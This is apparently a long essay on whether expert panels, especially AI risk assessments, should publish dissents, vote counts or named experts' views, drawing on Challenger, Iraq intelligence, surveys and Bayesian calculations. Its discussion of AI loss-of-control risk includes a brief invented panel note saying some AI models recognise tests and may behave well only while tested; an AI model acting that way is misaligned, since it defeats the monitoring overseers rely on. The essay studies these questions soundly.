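This episode is better evidence for requiring balanced membership and open procedures than for keeping expert panels' dissenters anonymous so that politicians can't use them. Wright didn't need an official panel's dissent to know whom to appoint, because the five had published their views for years. The episode also shows why a dissent is easier to interpret when it appears in the same document as the majority's view, with a count of how many members hold each.

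### When disagreement comes out later

A panel that hides its disagreements avoids a small loss of support now but risks a larger one if readers find out. Eleonore Batteux and colleagues tested a similar risk in *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic* (2022). They gave 328 British adults a government announcement about how well a COVID-19 vaccine worked. Half read a version that sounded certain and half read one that admitted uncertainty, before everyone received information that conflicted with the announcement.

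Willingness to be vaccinated fell more among people who had read the certain version, by about a third of a standard deviation. Their trust in the government also fell more. Admitting uncertainty at the start had partly protected the government from the later bad news.

Suppose that disclosing a disagreement lowers support by 0.12 standard deviations, as in Guo and colleagues' analysis, and that concealing it lowers support by 0.34 if it comes out later. Roughly, then, concealment loses more support on average whenever the chance of discovery is above 0.12 ÷ 0.34, or about 35%. The two numbers come from different subjects and measure somewhat different attitudes, so the threshold could easily be 20% or 60%. The calculation also covers only the panel's persuasiveness. Someone who thinks readers have a right to know about serious disagreements would want to disclose them even if the chance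 of discovery were zero.

Michael Bang Petersen and colleagues found a similar trade-off in experiments with more than 13,000 Americans and Danes, published in 2021. When health authorities were open about a vaccine's drawbacks, fewer people wanted it, but people trusted the authorities more than when the authorities gave vague reassurances. The vague reassurances didn't make people want the vaccine more. A panel that adopts a vague sentence to cover up a disagreement might likewise lose readers' trust without making them more likely to accept its conclusions.

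Neither experiment involved a panel that had hidden a dissent. The emails stolen from climate researchers at the University of East Anglia in 2009 come closer to such a case. They showed scientists arguing in private about how to present uncertain data. Several inquiries found no evidence of fraud, though some criticised the researchers for not being open enough. Anthony Leiserowitz and colleagues later found that the affair had reduced Americans' trust in climate scientists, mainly among people with conservative or strongly individualistic views. These people may have been inclined to distrust the scientists already, and the emails seemed to confirm their suspicions.

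Some readers suspect that dissent is being hidden even when none has leaked. Beebe and colleagues asked respondents how far they agreed, again on a scale from 1 to 7, that climate science often inappropriately silences minority views. Climate scientists clearly disagreed, averaging 2.7, but the undergraduates averaged 4.2, slightly on the side of agreeing. A panel that never publishes a dissent gives such readers no evidence against their suspicion, even if its members all agree.

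If famous members of an AI panel disagree, the chance that outsiders find out is probably well above 35%. Many of them give interviews, post opinions online and publish papers about the risks the panel assesses, so a journalist could find the conflict in an afternoon. A disagreement between two little-known officials might never become public.

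## What does a dissent tell the reader, and what does the name add?

Suppose a panel publishes a vote of seven to two. A reader who can't assess the evidence herself has to decide how far to trust the seven. The two dissents could affect that decision a lot or very little, depending on how often the members are right about such questions, whether they formed their views separately, and what reasons they give. A dissenter's name is useful to her as evidence only if it helps her judge one of these things.

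### Dang's argument for minority reports

Dang argues that when a scientific group can't reach a consensus, it should publish a minority report alongside the majority's. She assumes that readers want to know what the members believe and why. A consensus text can include only what every member accepts. A majority report avoids that limit, but on its own it leaves out the minority's reasons. With both reports, a reader can see how people who studied the same evidence reached different conclusions, and which assumptions led them there.

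The prospect of a dissent may also improve the majority's work. Dang quotes Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, who thought there was "nothing better than an impressive dissent" to make the judge writing for the majority refine her draft. This would benefit readers even if the dissent turned out to be wrong.

Dang answers several objections, including that published dissents would divide the group. She replies that the option to dissent reassured members of the Many Smiles Collaboration, who knew they would get credit for their work even if they disagreed. Another objection is that minority reports would multiply. From 1977 to 2013, the US National Institutes of Health ran a programme in which panels on disputed medical questions could write minority reports. The panels produced more than 160 consensus reports and only three minority reports. This suggests that minority reports would remain rare,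 though it could also mean that the drawbacks of dissenting deterred members who disagreed.

Her reply about fringe views is weaker. She thinks members who care about the truth can work out together which dissents are legitimate. But this gives the majority a say in whether its opponents may publish, a problem the IPCC also has. Miller's *When is Scientific Dissent Epistemically Inappropriate?* instead proposes that a dissent is inappropriate if it resulted from a politically illegitimate process, if it unfairly distributes the risks of being wrong, or if the dissenter's standards of evidence fall outside the accepted range. A panel could apply these tests without first deciding whether the dissenter is right, but its members might well disagree about what counts as unfair.

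The objection Dang takes most seriously is that a company or political group could use minority reports to cast doubt on a finding and delay regulation. She concedes that nobody can rule this out, and she accepts that minority reports may not suit a field that special interests have already captured. She therefore wants both the majority and the minority to sign their reports, so that readers can see who is behind each. This is her main argument for names, and most of her other arguments apply equally to unsigned reports.

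### Why unanimity can be less convincing

In *Should We Aim for Consensus?* (2010), the philosopher John Beatty and the political theorist Alfred Moore argued that a group's conclusion gets its authority from the quality of the discussion behind it. A persistent minority can be good evidence of that quality. Suppose two dissenters report that their colleagues heard them out and answered them seriously, but accept that the majority's view should stand as the group's position. A reader then knows that the conclusion has survived criticism from people who understand the subject. If the vote is unanimous, the reader can't tell whether anyone pressed an objection.

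According to De Pryck and Hulme's *Scientific Consensus-seeking* (2022), Beatty and Moore also worried that a demand for unanimity may lead experts to agree prematurely to protect the group's authority. In *Consensus*, Beatty adds that "consensus" at the IPCC means only that nobody openly objects, which does not show how far each member agrees.

In *Consensus versus Unanimity*, Dellsén works out when some dissent should make a reader more confident. He imagines 100 experts, of whom at least 51 accept a theory. The reader thinks there is a 1% chance that nearly all of the other 49 copied the majority. Otherwise, each of the 49 judges the theory independently and is right 90% of the time. If the theory is true, about 44 of these independent judges should accept it, making 95 acceptances in total. The chance that all 49 would accept it is only about 0.6%, so complete agreement makes copying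 look much more likely. In this example, 95 acceptances support the theory most strongly, and 100 support it only about as well as 86.

Dellsén's result depends on experts being fallible about the question. Dellsén excludes cases such as every expert agreeing that the Earth is round, where the best explanation is that the question is easy. When a vote on a harder question is unanimous, the reader has to decide whether the evidence was clearer than she thought or the experts influenced each other. FDA advisers were still unanimous on 29% of questions after they began voting simultaneously, so copying during the vote can't be the only cause of unanimity.

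### The case for speaking with one voice

The traditional defence of consensus, as De Pryck and Hulme describe it, is that trained people who apply the same rules to the same evidence should reach the same conclusion. On this view, an open split suggests that they haven't tried hard enough to resolve it or have let their politics interfere. Science probably doesn't work this way. In an experiment that De Pryck and Hulme cite, Raphael Silberzahn and colleagues gave 29 teams of researchers the same data and asked whether football referees gave more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect and nine didn't.

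The philosopher Stephen John has a better defence, based on how readers react. In *Epistemic trust and the ethics of science communication*, he denies that scientists have any basic duty to be open or transparent. Many people have a mistaken idea of how science works, so a closer look at real scientists may lead them to distrust sound results. In a reply to John, Moore (2018) writes that most of the controversy over the emails stolen from climate researchers in 2009 seemed to come from people who judged the scientists' private conversations by a misleading image of good science. A panel that prints its arguments could leave readers with less accurate beliefs than one that prints only its conclusion.

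John (2016), in *From Social Values to P‐Values*, argues that how much evidence someone should demand depends partly on what she stands to lose if the claim is wrong. A person who fears expensive regulation can therefore reasonably want more proof than a scientist who doesn't. John thinks she still has no good reason to reject the IPCC's findings, because the IPCC's standards are high enough that they should satisfy people of any politics.

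That works well for the question of whether humans are warming the planet, but badly for extreme risks, which can be serious long before anyone can prove them to a high standard. The sea-level range the IPCC published in 2007 is an example. A single voice also encourages the misleading image that worries John. De Pryck and Hulme point out that many of the IPCC's critics also believe proper science ends in unanimity, so they think one dissenter discredits a finding.

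Dellsén takes a middle position. He thinks some dissent can strengthen a reader's confidence, but he advises scientists who speak to the public to report the consensus, or how opinion in their field divides, rather than their individual opinions. His argument therefore supports publishing a vote count more than publishing signed dissents.

### Nine votes

A calculation shows how much a dissent can matter. Suppose nine panel members vote independently on whether a claim is true, and each is right 70% of the time, whether the claim is true or false. Before the vote, the reader puts the odds that the claim is true at 1 to 1.

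A member who is right 70% of the time votes yes on 70% of true claims and 30% of false ones. Each yes vote therefore multiplies the odds by 0.7 ÷ 0.3, or about 2.33, and each no vote divides them by the same number. If supporters are right with probability p and dissenters with probability q, the formula is:

new odds = old odds × (p ÷ (1 − p))^(number of yes votes) ÷ (q ÷ (1 − q))^(number of no votes)

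| Vote | Calculation | Odds multiplied by | Chance the claim is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9–0 | 2.33⁹ | about 2,050 | 99.95% |
| 7–2 | 2.33⁷ ÷ 2.33² | about 69 | 98.6% |
| 7–2, and the dissenters are right 90% of the time | 2.33⁷ ÷ 9² | about 4.6 | 82% |
| 7–2, and the seven all rely on one source | 2.33 ÷ 2.33² | about 0.43 | 30% |

In the second row, the reader was almost certain before she heard about the two dissents, and she still is. In the third row, the dissenters are better judges of the question, and the chance that the majority is wrong rises from about 1% to 18%. In the last row, the seven have all read the same study and added nothing of their own, so they count as one voice. Two independent dissenters outweigh them, and the reader should side with the minority.

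Real panels usually fall between the second and last rows, because members share some of their evidence but not all of it. If the seven provided as much evidence as three independent members, for instance, the factor would be 2.33 and the claim would have a 70% chance of being true.

The 9–0 result is also fragile. Dewan, in *When Consensus Acquits*, uses the same formula for a court but adds a small chance that someone has forced the judges to convict. With a 1% chance of this, a 9–0 vote multiplies the odds by only about 5:

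(0.99 × 0.7⁹ + 0.01) ÷ (0.99 × 0.3⁹ + 0.01) ≈ 5

A 7–2 vote still multiplies the odds by 69, because judges under orders would not have produced two dissents. If there were even a 1 in 1,750 chance that the vote was forced, a 9–0 result would be no more convincing than a 7–2 one.

Dewan's assumption is too harsh for most scientific panels. Judges who are forced to agree convict whatever the facts are, but scientists who copy each other usually start from someone's honest reading of the evidence, so their agreement is still informative. Dewan also distinguishes forcing everyone to agree from packing a court with a reliable majority. A packed court can let its dissenters write whatever they like because they will lose anyway, so their dissents don't show that the court is working well.

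Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, found a similar pattern with police line-ups, using error rates from eyewitness experiments. They assumed that one line-up in 10,000 was so badly arranged that 90% of witnesses would pick the suspect, guilty or not. The case against the suspect was strongest with five unanimous witnesses, and weaker with ten than with three.

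### Mistaking eminence for accuracy

In the formula, a dissenter's identity can matter in two ways. The reader may learn from it how often she is right about this kind of question, or whether she used different evidence from everyone else.

Readers may judge the dissenters by their fame instead. Suppose the two dissenters have won major prizes but are right 70% of the time, like their colleagues. A reader who assumes that prizewinners are right 90% of the time will multiply the odds that the panel is right by 4.6, when she should multiply them by 69. She will think the panel is about twelve times as likely to be wrong as it is, although she has learned nothing about the evidence.

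Eminent people may be better judges of questions close to the work that made them eminent, but they are not necessarily better forecasters. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock reported on about two decades of predictions by 284 experts on politics and economics. The experts whom journalists consulted most were, if anything, less accurate than the others. Media fame differs from standing among one's peers, so this finding doesn't settle the matter for prizewinning scientists, but it is a reason to ask for their track record.

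Readers may also make the opposite mistake and ignore an unknown dissenter who is the only specialist on the panel. A description such as "the panel's only ice-sheet modeller" would help them more than her name.

### Feynman's appendix on the space shuttle

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board, because a rubber O-ring seal had failed in one of its two booster rockets. President Reagan appointed a commission to investigate, which included the Nobel Prize-winning physicist Richard Feynman. In an appendix to the commission's report, *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, Feynman compared estimates of how likely a shuttle was to fail. Working engineers put the risk at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, and NASA's managers put it at 1 in 100,000. He pointed out that if the managers were right, NASA could launch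 a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

He also collected estimates for the main engines alone.

| Source | Chance that the engines cause a failure on one flight |
|---|---|
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, which made the engines | 1 in 10,000 |
| Engineers at NASA's Marshall centre | 1 in 300 |
| An independent engineer who advised NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |
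| Feynman, counting only faults that nobody had found yet | At least 1 in 500 |

The engineers also disagreed with one another by a factor of 100 or more. A reader who knew only that "engineers" and "managers" disagreed would have missed this.

Feynman (1987) says he got some of these figures by asking three engineers and a manager at Marshall to write down their estimates separately. The engineers all wrote about 1 in 200, slightly higher than the figure Feynman later printed. The manager wrote that he couldn't quantify the risk, and when Feynman pressed him, he said 1 in 100,000. Because the answers were written, the engineers didn't hear their manager's number first.

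Readers can check most of the appendix without trusting its author. Solid-fuel rockets had failed on 121 of nearly 2,900 earlier flights, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought careful selection and inspection might bring this below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000. He also disputed NASA's claim that the seals had a safety factor of three, which officials based on an earlier flight where hot gas had burned a third of the way through an O-ring's radius. Feynman compared this to a bridge with a crack a third of the way through a beam. The beam wasn't designed to crack at all, so there was no safety factor.

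The accident had already given readers a strong reason to believe the higher figures. Challenger was lost on the 25th shuttle flight. At a risk of 1 in 100,000 per flight, the chance of losing a shuttle by then would have been about 1 in 4,000. At 1 in 100, it would have been 22%. By July 2005, NASA itself put the risk at 1 in 100, as The New York Times' *NASA Puts Shuttle Mission's Risk at 1 in 100* (2005) reported. The shuttles made 135 flights in all, and two ended in disaster.

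Feynman's appendix was closer to a concurring opinion than to the dissent people often remember. He signed the commission's main report, and his disagreement was mainly with NASA. But he objected to a recommendation that the government continue to support NASA, which he said the commission had never discussed at a meeting. He had also discovered that the other commissioners hadn't seen his paper, although a senior member of staff had promised to show it to them. He sent a telegram asking the chairman, William Rogers, to remove his signature unless the recommendation was dropped and his paper appeared without further cuts. As a compromise, the commission changed the recommendation to a concluding thought that "urges" support, and printed his paper as an appendix.

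Feynman's fame probably mattered most before anyone outside the commission read the appendix, because an obscure member who threatened to withdraw her signature would have had much less bargaining power. His fame also drew journalists, but most of their questions at his press conference were about his quarrel with Rogers.

The names of the people who supplied his evidence mattered much less. Feynman identified most of them only by their jobs, which was enough to show that the people closest to the hardware were usually more worried than their managers. The evening before the launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters argued against flying in such cold weather, and their managers overruled them. The engineers had a good argument, but the senior NASA officials who could have stopped the launch later testified that they hadn't heard it.

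### The State Department's dissent on Iraq

In October 2002, shortly before Congress voted on authorising war with Iraq, US intelligence agencies completed a classified estimate of its weapons programmes. Most of them judged that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. The State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research disagreed. It thought Iraq was making at least a limited effort to acquire nuclear-related capabilities, but it didn't find the evidence for a comprehensive programme compelling. The dissent carried the bureau's name rather than any analyst's, so it isn't a named dissent as defined earlier.

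Much of the argument concerned aluminium tubes that Iraq had tried to buy. The CIA thought they were for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium for bombs. Specialists at the Department of Energy, which had experience of building centrifuges, thought the tubes were poorly suited to this and were probably for artillery rockets. The State Department's analysts relied on the specialists' judgment. Yet the Department of Energy agreed with the majority that Iraq was rebuilding its programme, because of other evidence. A count of agencies would have included it in the majority without showing that it rejected one of the majority's main pieces of evidence.

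Few of the people who had to decide on the war seem to have studied these arguments. In 2004 the *Washington Post* reported, citing congressional aides, that no more than six senators and a handful of House members had read beyond the summary. An unclassified version gave the public even less detail. It said that most specialists thought the tubes were for enriching uranium and that some disagreed, but not that the government's centrifuge experts were among those who disagreed. This is one of the clearest cases in which attribution would have helped readers, and naming the department would have been enough.

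Naming the source of a dissent didn't guarantee that it had influence, however. In February 2003, Secretary of State Colin Powell presented the case against Iraq to the UN Security Council. He acknowledged that experts disagreed about the tubes but argued that they were for centrifuges, against the view of his own department's analysts. He did leave out a claim that Iraq had sought uranium in Africa, which those analysts had called highly dubious.

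After the invasion, American inspectors concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991 and found no evidence of a concerted effort to restart it. The dissenters were much closer to the truth than the majority, although they too had overestimated what Iraq was doing.

The same estimate also shows that agencies relying on one source can all be wrong. None of them dissented from the judgment that Iraq had biological weapons, which was false. A presidential commission found in 2005 that almost all their information about Iraq's supposed mobile biological laboratories came from a single defector, code-named Curveball, who had made it up. A reader who looked only for dissents would have had no warning of the error.

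### The dissents people remember

The dissents by Feynman and the State Department's analysts are famous partly because events proved them right. Journalists and historians have little reason to write about dissenters who were wrong, so the well-known cases make dissenters seem right more often than they are.

Suppose that 20 of 100 published dissents turn out to be correct, and that people remember 80% of the correct ones and 10% of the others. They will remember 16 dissents that were right and 8 that were wrong, and conclude that dissenters are right two-thirds of the time rather than one-fifth.

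James Q. Wilson, one of the country's most eminent political scientists, dissented from the 2004 National Research Council review of guns and violence. The rest of the committee found that the evidence didn't show whether laws making it easier to carry a concealed gun raised or lowered crime. Wilson thought the evidence showed that these laws reduced murder. Later research has mostly pointed the other way. In 2019 John Donohue and colleagues estimated that ten years after a state passed such a law, its violent crime rate was 13–15% higher than it would otherwise have been.

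A fair test would use every dissent that one body published over a period chosen before anyone checked the outcomes. The European Medicines Agency's divergent positions might be suitable, because researchers could follow each medicine for years. They would also need to follow medicines on which the committee was unanimous. If the committee turned out to be wrong in 20% of the cases with a dissent and 2% of the cases without one, most dissenters would have been mistaken, but a dissent would still be a useful warning.

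## How could an AI risk assessment show which eminent researchers disagree?

An assessing body can name the researchers on each side of a dispute only if it knows what each of them thinks about the same question. The best-known AI researchers have spoken publicly about the risk of losing control of AI, but at different times and often about different aspects of it. In surveys, hundreds of experts answer the same question, but the results rarely show who gave which answer. A long-running poll of economists uses exact questions and publishes the answers by name, and it has now covered AI.

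### Where four well-known researchers stand

Clare and colleagues focus on AI systems escaping human control. They set aside a more gradual version, in which people rely on AI so heavily that they stop making important decisions themselves. A researcher could think one of these likely and the other far-fetched, so an assessing body has to specify which one it is asking about.

Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton are among the researchers who worry about extreme risks from AI. In 2024 they and 23 colleagues published "Managing Extreme AI Risks amid Rapid Progress" in *Science*. Clare and colleagues cite it for the view that outcomes as extreme as human extinction are plausible. Bengio was also the lead author of the 2025 paper "Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks".

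Yann LeCun is on the other side. In 2023 he put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI below 1%, according to Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*

Arvind Narayanan is harder to place. His argument that AI is a normal technology puts him closer to LeCun, but it isn't an estimate of the chance of losing control. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), a study of expert forecasts, found that most experts expect much slower progress than the leaders of AI companies do. Narayanan is one of its 23 co-authors, but the forecasts come from a large panel, and his name on the paper doesn't reveal his own.

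Bengio, Hinton and Narayanan, unlike LeCun, have formal roles in the Safety Report. Hinton and three other senior advisers, Stuart Russell, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, co-wrote the *Science* paper. A patient reader can therefore work out from the bibliography that at least four advisers have publicly taken the worried side, but can't tell where advisers who haven't published on the question stand.

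These statements don't show how far apart the two sides are. Someone could call extinction plausible and mean 1%, or 50%. LeCun's figure is more specific, but it is about three years old and covers existential catastrophe, which is narrower than loss of control. People could lose control of an AI system, suffer terrible harm, and still survive.

### What they disagree about

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to break down arguments about AI from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast. They sorted the premises into facts, forecasts, causal claims, definitions and values, then looked for where opposing arguments diverged.

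They compared LeCun with Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who, according to Field, puts the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99%. Both men consider human extinction unacceptable and agree about the current state of the technology. LeCun expects personal AI assistants to block manipulative AI systems much as spam filters block junk mail. He also thinks breakthroughs will spread too quickly for anyone to gain a lasting advantage. Yampolskiy compares permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. He thinks control would require extremely complex software to run for a century or more without a single bug, and people would get no second chance after a failure. The two therefore disagree mainly about how fast AI will improve and whether people could recover from mistakes.

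The other interviews showed a similar pattern. Of 209 conclusions about existential risk, 106 were pessimistic and 87 optimistic, and the two sides mostly differed over forecasts and causes rather than values. This is encouraging for an assessing body, because evidence can in principle settle such disagreements. But guests on one podcast aren't a representative sample of researchers. Also, across all topics, about three-quarters of the conclusions depended on at least one premise that the speaker left unstated and the language models had to fill in.

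Field has a different explanation, that many sceptics haven't read much safety research. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written machine-learning papers, and 111 replied. He asked how well they knew terms such as "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than people). Of those who knew that term well, 15% agreed that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest.

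This doesn't show that reading the research would change sceptics' minds, because people who are already worried have more reason to read it. Field also gave his participants short articles, including some that warned about AI, and their opinions hardly changed. Unfamiliarity is also unlikely to explain the dispute between Hinton and LeCun, which has been public for years.

### How widely do researchers differ?

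*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the largest survey that Field discusses, covered people who had published at AI conferences. Roughly 40% of respondents put the chance of catastrophic outcomes above 10%. So even before the latest systems, serious concern was common among AI researchers but far from universal.

In Field's smaller survey, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that people generally overstate these risks. The two figures add up to 120%, so at least about a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both. A newspaper could have cited only the first figure to report that most experts were worried, or only the second to report that nearly half were not.

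The results also depend on who counts as an expert. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) consulted 272 people, nearly all of whom had worked on AI risk for at least two years. People who think AI risk is a distraction are unlikely to have that experience. Of those who gave a region, 79% were in North America or Europe. Only nine people said they worked for a company developing the most advanced AI.

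*Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026), a survey of people who build AI and language technologies, found that 33% had a favourable view of AI's long-term impact, compared with 56% of experts in a 2025 Pew Research Center survey. The difference may be due to who took part, but opinion could also have changed between the surveys. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, lists selection bias, question framing and anchoring (staying close to a number one has just seen) among the main weaknesses of expert surveys.

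Surveys like these can't show which eminent researchers disagree. Field, for example, told his participants that he was collecting no personal information, so he couldn't name the dissenters even if a government asked.

### Economists who vote under their own names

The Clark Center, part of the University of Chicago's business school, polls more than 80 economists on its US and European panels. All are senior faculty at elite universities, according to Chicago Booth's *Clark Center Panels*. They vote on precisely worded statements and can add comments.

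In one US poll, the Clark Center asked economists whether AI would substantially increase unemployment in advanced countries over the next ten years. The results page lists 45 economists by name and university, with columns for each person's vote and confidence and a link to their past votes. It also charts the results weighted by confidence, so less confident votes count for less. Four economists are marked "Did Not Answer", so readers don't mistake their silence for agreement.

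The comments are at least as useful as the votes. Erik Hurst and James Stock suggested that people who lose their jobs to AI may stop looking for work, in which case they aren't counted as unemployed. Hilary Hoynes was more confident that inequality would rise than that unemployment would rise. An economist with these views could vote against the statement and still expect AI to harm many workers.

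Daron Acemoglu, a senior adviser to the 2026 Safety Report, wrote that AI companies could choose a path that avoids this unemployment but aren't pursuing it. In the report's section on jobs, Clare and colleagues write that some economists predict modest effects, while others expect AI to reduce wages and employment significantly if it outperforms people at nearly all tasks. Readers can't tell from this passage where Acemoglu stands, although he explained his view to the Clark Center under his own name.

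An AI panel might have more trouble finding people willing to have their votes published, because many of its experts would have less secure jobs than senior professors. Unlike the Safety Report's advisers, the Clark Center's economists also joined a panel that publishes its members' votes.

### Forecasters who stay anonymous

The study that Narayanan co-wrote describes the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute started in June 2025. The panel's 339 experts are 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. They answer five or six questions a month and receive about $2,000 a year, plus prizes for accuracy.

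For many questions, each expert gives a low, a middle and a high estimate. This lets Murphy and colleagues separate how unsure each expert is from how much the experts differ, which a single range would mix together. Each of the two accounts for about half of the total variation. If every expert is unsure, a government may need more research, but if they confidently give different answers, it should first find out why.

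Some of the differences are large. A quarter of the experts expect drugs discovered with AI to bring in most of the revenue from newly approved US drugs in 2040, while another quarter expect them to bring in less than 10%.

Murphy and colleagues report these forecasts for groups of experts rather than for named individuals. The panel includes 12 people from *TIME* magazine's lists of the most influential people in AI, but readers can't see whether those 12 agree with the rest.

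The researchers can still check for bias without naming anyone. They found that 28% of respondents had ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many people work on AI safety, compared with 14% of those invited. Employees of the top AI companies made up 8% of respondents but 18% of those invited. Adjusting for these differences hardly changed the results.

They also plan to check whether the experts who forecast the near future most accurately have different views about the long term. Some early checks are already possible. In spring 2026, the median expert predicted that by the end of the year, the best AI model would complete software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours, with an 80% success rate. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the testing organisation METR had already measured a model at 3.1 hours before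 the survey closed. With enough results like this, a reader could learn what the most accurate forecasters think about the long term without knowing who they are. That would probably be more useful than learning what the most famous ones think.

### One finding written in five ways

Suppose a panel of 40 experts disagrees about how likely humans are to lose control of AI. It could report the disagreement in any of the following ways. The panel, its members and its results are invented, but the outside researchers' positions in the last version are real.

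1. Unattributed sentence: "Experts disagree about whether people will lose control of AI. Some consider this implausible, while others think it likely enough to deserve attention."
2. Anonymous distribution: "We asked members for the chance that people will lose control of an AI system by the end of 2040 and fail to regain it within a year. The median answer was 6%. A quarter of members answered 1% or less, and a quarter answered 20% or more."
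3. Recorded vote: "Statement: The chance of this happening by the end of 2040 is at least 5%. Agree, 22. Disagree, 18. The appendix gives each member's name, vote, confidence and reasons."
4. Signed note with a reply: "Marta Lind puts the chance below 1% because she expects monitoring to catch dangerous behaviour early. The other members reply that some AI models can already tell when someone is testing them, so they may behave well only during tests."
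5. Named outside experts: "Geoffrey Hinton has co-written a paper warning of extreme risks (2024). Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of an existential catastrophe at 99% (2024), and Yann LeCun puts it below 1% (2023)."

| Version | Shows how many disagree? | Gives their reasons? | Whom does it name? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unattributed sentence | No | Only if the authors add them | Nobody |
| Anonymous distribution | Yes, and by how much | Only if the authors add them | Nobody |
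| Recorded vote | Yes | Yes, if members comment | Every member |
| Signed note with a reply | Only those who sign | Yes, on both sides | The dissenters |
| Named outside experts | No | Rarely | People the panel selects |

An unattributed sentence, such as "some members think X, while others think Y", is the easiest to produce, since members need to agree only on the wording. Readers learn from it that the question is open, and it puts nobody under pressure. But "some" and "others" could stand for 39 members and one. Many readers will probably imagine something closer to an even split, so the sentence can create false balance.

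The distribution shows readers that most members think the risk is fairly small but a sizeable minority think it is very serious. Publishing it also leaves the least room for deference to fame, because a Turing Award winner's estimate counts the same as anyone else's. The panel has to write a precise question and collect the estimates separately, before members hear what an eminent chair thinks. The main danger is that readers will treat 6%, the median of 40 guesses about something that has never happened, as a measurement.

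The recorded vote lets readers look up how a particular member voted and consider whether her job or research might have influenced her, but it also lets her employer or government look her up. The count doesn't show how far apart members are. Members who estimate 4% and 6% are on opposite sides, while members who estimate 6% and 60% are on the same side, so a journalist might describe a split of 22 to 18 as a deep division when many members nearly agree. A panel using this system would need its members' consent when they join and should have them all vote at the same time.

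Lind's note is the most useful version for someone who wants to assess the arguments. The reply prompts readers to ask whether monitoring still works when a model can recognise a test. But the note doesn't show whether Lind is alone or whether ten colleagues agree with her and didn't want to sign. Printing a note and a reply of equal length side by side can also make the two camps look equal. The panel would have to give both sides time to write and limit the length, and it should state how many members support the note.

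Naming outside experts shows readers that the panel knows about a dispute they may have seen in the news. It also invites the most deference to fame, because readers learn almost nothing about these people except who they are. The list is likely to favour extreme positions, since "99%" and "below 1%" are easier to quote than a long explanation of why the answer is uncertain. To compile the list fairly, the panel would have to decide who is eminent enough to include and then contact each of them.

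### The arguments for and against names

The FDA and Dang both favour naming experts because it makes them accountable. Another reason applies in AI, where the most famous researchers already disagree in public. If an official panel doesn't explain who disagrees about what, readers will learn this from journalists and social media, probably without the reasons or the numbers.

Supporters of anonymity argue that it produces more honest answers. In structured expert judgment, a formal method of collecting estimates from specialists, organisers publish the experts' names and affiliations but don't reveal who gave which estimate. This is meant to encourage candour, according to the online encyclopedia Knowledge (XXG). The organisers keep a record that links names to answers, so that whoever commissioned the study can have it reviewed. The Delphi method, which several AI forecasting projects have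 used, also relies on anonymity. Experts answer in several rounds and see anonymous feedback from the others before each revision.

The private record provides some accountability. For example, a reviewer could check whether everyone with ties to AI companies gave a low estimate, and publish the result without exposing any individual. But the public would have to trust the reviewer, and people who already suspect a panel of hiding dissent may not.

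The experiment with coloured jars somewhat supports the argument for anonymity, but FDA advisers and the Clark Center's economists regularly answer difficult questions under their own names. Naming seems most workable when people have agreed to it beforehand, everyone has to answer, and they can explain what they mean. Hinton, LeCun and other outside experts haven't agreed to these conditions.

### Experts who never agreed to be on the list

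If a panel lists outside experts without asking them, it has to work out their positions from their publications, which is easy to get wrong because an author can discuss an argument without accepting it. One of the four sources that Clare and colleagues cite for the sceptical view is "AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey", which Yampolskiy co-wrote. A list of sceptics compiled from these citations would therefore include Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of catastrophe at 99%. It would also include Carina Prunkl, a lead writer of the Safety Report itself, who co-wrote another of the four, a philosophical analysis of popular arguments against AI existential risk.

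An assessment could send each researcher the exact question and print only their replies. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey of expert forecasts about AI systems that might have minds, thanks by name the 26 participants who explicitly agreed to this and thanks the others anonymously. But agreeing to be listed as a participant is a smaller step than agreeing to let a government body publish one's estimate of catastrophic risk.

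The panel would also have to decide how to treat people who don't reply. Printing "Did Not Answer" is fair to economists who joined a polling panel, but less fair to a researcher who never asked to take part and may have been busy. It could also pressure people into giving answers they haven't thought through. If the panel left out people who don't reply, the list might consist mostly of people who enjoy public arguments.

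Another option is to survey a large, clearly defined group instead of naming a few famous researchers. In *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, Bommasani (2025) proposes that NeurIPS, the leading AI conference, which more than 16,000 people attended in 2024, organise efforts to find out what researchers agree on. In his view, the Safety Report should keep to summarising evidence and could report the results of these efforts. He recognises that the conference's close ties to the AI industry could be a problem, but thinks its organisers could manage this as they already manage conflicts of interest in peer review.

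Bommasani recommends the IPCC as a model and describes its reports as including comments that reflect dissent by authors or reviewers. This description is too generous, because the IPCC doesn't print signed dissents by its authors. A conference that copied the IPCC's procedures would still need a way for authors to dissent under their own names.

### Views that change between editions

In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, LEAP's experts estimated how much AI would affect society by 2040, using a scale on which credit cards are a 7 and the rise of humans is a 10. Their average rose only from 7.86 to 8.06, but the Forecasting Research Institute reports that 15% of participants raised their forecast by more than a point and 11% lowered theirs by more than a point.

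If a list of named experts changed at the same rate, about a quarter of its entries would be noticeably out of date after nine months. Because the Safety Report appears roughly once a year, a panel that named people would need to date every position and ask each person again for each edition, and it should check old figures such as LeCun's before reusing them.

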